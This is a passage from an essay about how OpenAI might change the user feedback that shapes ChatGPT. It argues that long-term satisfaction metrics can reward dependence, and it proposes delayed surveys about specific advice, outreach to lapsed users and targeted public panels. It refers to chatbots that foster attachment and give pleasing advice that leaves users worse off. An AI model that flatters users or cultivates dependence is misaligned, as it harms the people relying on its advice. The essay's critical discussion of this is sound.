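The remaining remedies would change which feedback OpenAI uses. In April 2025 the company said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not define the term. If it means counting whether people return after three months instead of the next day, it would reward dependence as readily as usefulness, since people in the four-week trials grew more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. OpenAI would do better to ask people later about a specific piece of advice. For example, it could ask the café owner in the spring, when her accounts have come in, whether ChatGPT had helped her decide well.

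That survey would have to reach people who had stopped using ChatGPT, or it would repeat the school's mistake of consulting only the parents who stayed. It would also have to ask people how things turned out for them, as well as whether they were satisfied, to find those who hadn't connected their losses to the chatbot.

Public input on default behaviour could bring in people who aren't customers. OpenAI has consulted the public on its Model Spec and changed some rules as a result. A consultation open to anyone, though, would probably attract the same people who sign petitions. Choosing participants at random would help, but it wouldn't reliably bring in the people most at risk. By OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, so a random panel of 1,000 users would include one or two of them on average. OpenAI would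 have to deliberately invite people who have recovered from such a crisis and the families of those who didn't.
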